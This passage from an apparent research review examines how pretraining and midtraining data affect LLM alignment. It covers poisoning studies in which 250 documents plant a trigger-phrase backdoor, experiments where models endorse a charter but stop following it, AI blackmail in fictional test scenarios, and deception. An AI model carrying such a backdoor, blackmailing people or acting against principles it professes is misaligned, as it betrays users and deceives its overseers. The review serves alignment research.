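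Adding the aligned documents late was also efficient. One version trained on only 500 million tokens of them, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, at the very end. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had trained on about ten times as many of these tokens throughout. The late versions also allow a better-controlled comparison with the unfiltered model, because they share its pretraining checkpoint. The models with documents added throughout had a different data order.

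Each main condition has only one run, and the reported uncertainty reflects only variation in prompt wording. A 6-point difference could therefore be chance, though a 25-point one is unlikely to be. The models with added aligned documents averaged 2 to 4 points lower on general benchmarks.

### The number and share of harmful documents

The added documents made up about 1 percent of training, far more than a malicious outsider could easily place in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with documents that taught models an unwanted response to a trigger phrase.

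The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 training tokens per parameter in the main runs. They included 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents in the training data and ran each combination with three seeds. The unwanted response did not appear with 100 harmful documents, but with 250 it appeared at every model size, although these documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016 percent for the largest.

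In the Hubble suite, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that models memorized the same inserted texts less when the corpus was five times as large. Model size might explain the difference. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more data in their main runs, and larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the dilution. Wei and colleagues instead compared models of the same size.

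But model size can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and the effect was similar. In fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model.

The dose is more promising. The table gives the average distance between exposures, calculated from the published totals. An exposure is one harmful document in Souly and colleagues' study and one copy of an inserted text in Hubble.

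| Experiment | Exposures | Size of corpus | Tokens between exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600M | 250 | 12 billion | 0.05 billion |
| Souly and colleagues, 13B | 250 | 260 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Hubble, smaller corpus | 256 | 100 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Hubble, larger corpus | 256 | 500 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Hubble, smaller corpus | 16 | 100 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Hubble, larger corpus | 16 | 500 billion | 31 billion |

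The harmful documents were about as frequent as Hubble's most repeated texts. At 256 copies, simple membership inference was almost perfect in both Hubble model sizes, even with the larger corpus. The effect of dilution is easier to see at 4 or 16 copies, where memorization is still incomplete. The harmful documents were much longer than Hubble's insertions, so 250 of them contained around 17 times as many tokens as 256 copies of an average inserted text.

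A test with only three doses could also miss moderate dilution. Suppose that the number of documents needed, N, grows with the size of the corpus, D, as

N ∝ D^a

The value of a would be 1 if only the share mattered and 0 if only the number did. At every size, the number needed was between 100 and 250, so it grew at most 2.5-fold. The corpus grew about 22-fold in the main runs, which limits a to roughly 0.3 (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 22). Where model size was fixed, the corpus grew only fourfold, and the limit is 0.66. These results rule out a fixed share but still allow considerable dilution. They are compatible with Hubble's if the required number of exposures rises with the size of the corpus, but less than proportionally.

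The different outcomes measured may also contribute. Hubble measures memory of particular passages, while the harmful documents all taught the same response. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so later training may do little to counteract that response. General model quality, a third outcome, seems to follow another pattern. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that error on clean text rose approximately as a power of the share of corrupted tokens, though the relationship changed during training.

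Training length explains less, because the two studies overlap in tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues' fixed-size runs used 10 to 40, and the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models used about 12 and 62. Length probably matters more for the fine-tuning result, since a few thousand steps leave much less time for forgetting than Hubble's 238,500.

Both studies found that training without further exposure weakens what the model learned. Souly and colleagues added harmful documents halfway through the training of Pythia 6.9B, then continued on clean data. The learned response faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the documents. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training.

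To settle the question, researchers could train the same models on both kinds of text, keep model size fixed, and test many doses between 4 and 256 in corpora of different sizes.

### Carrying results over to larger, post-trained models

The evidence that results carry over to larger models is strongest for results about knowledge. Marosi and Antal measured how much removing training examples delayed six language skills in models of up to 1 billion parameters, then used those measurements to predict the delays in 7-billion-parameter models with a small average error. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with model size also supports this, although filtering also becomes easier to undo.

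The right amount of filtering may change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and finds that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered data can work best. Safety filters have a different purpose, but how much they reduce general performance could also depend on scale, so measurements on small models may not predict the effect on larger ones.

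Results about behaviour are harder to extend. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They used midtraining, a stage between the main training and post-training, to teach models about a fictional shipping service whose AI dispatchers either follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

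When following the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if its 190 million tokens of midtraining had described dispatchers who followed it. This fell to 13 percent when just 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or tens of thousands of tokens, were replaced with ones that favoured the cheapest crew.

In ordinary conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. This is a serious problem for tests in which a model picks an action from a written list, like the one Tice and colleagues used, because a model may endorse the right principle but not act on it.

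The effect of midtraining on the charter also depended on the type of post-training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points when post-training was fine-tuning on examples. With reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of showing examples, the increase was only 8 points when the model answered without reasoning first. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 OpenAI study in which the effects of such midtraining tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning.

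Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more durable effects. Training on documents about the company's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail in fictional test scenarios from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment with one of the company's smaller classes of model, the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. That training pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas Baines and colleagues deliberately included examples that pushed the opposite way.

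Kutasov and colleagues also believe that the blackmail came largely from expectations learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In support, they found that the model behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But they added new documents, and adding good examples can reduce a behaviour whatever caused it. They never trained a model without the suspected stories, so their explanation remains untested.

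Testing only small models can also hide an effect that appears in larger ones. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining with up to 50 million tokens did not change the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model, but it did affect models with 12 billion parameters or more. Most of their conditions had only one seed, and the shipping task is much simpler than real use.

The evidence supports using small base models to estimate how a filter will affect factual knowledge. These models can also help identify which data to test for effects on behaviour, but they are poor predictors of how large those effects will be after post-training. The order and type of later training can matter more than anything in the original corpus.

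### Questions that no public pair answers

None of these pairs can show whether deceptive behaviour comes from particular pretraining data. The models that Tice and colleagues trained come closest, because some of the questions used to test them involve deception. But choosing a deceptive answer is different from carrying out a deception over many steps, which the researchers say their models are not capable enough to do. A suitable pair would need one model that sometimes deceives in realistic tasks and a twin trained on the same data except for a defined set of documents, with identical post-training for both.

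Even then, the cause might not lie in any identifiable documents. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on artificial records of AI agents at work, including agents prompted to misbehave. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not remove the resulting misalignment, perhaps because the models also learned it from word choice or the order of actions. If the same is true of pretraining, data attribution methods that score one document at a time could miss the cause.

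Researchers also don't know whether a general tendency, unlike a response to a trigger phrase, depends on the number of relevant documents or their share of the training data. Tice and colleagues list this as future work. No one has published a pair of models whose training data differs only in negative portrayals of AI and that have both gone through the reinforcement learning now common in commercial models.

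Chance variation is an obstacle to all of this. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so training ten seeds for both members of one pair would take about 400,000. Branching from a shared checkpoint, as in the pronoun experiment, would take far less compute but would suit only questions about data seen late in training.
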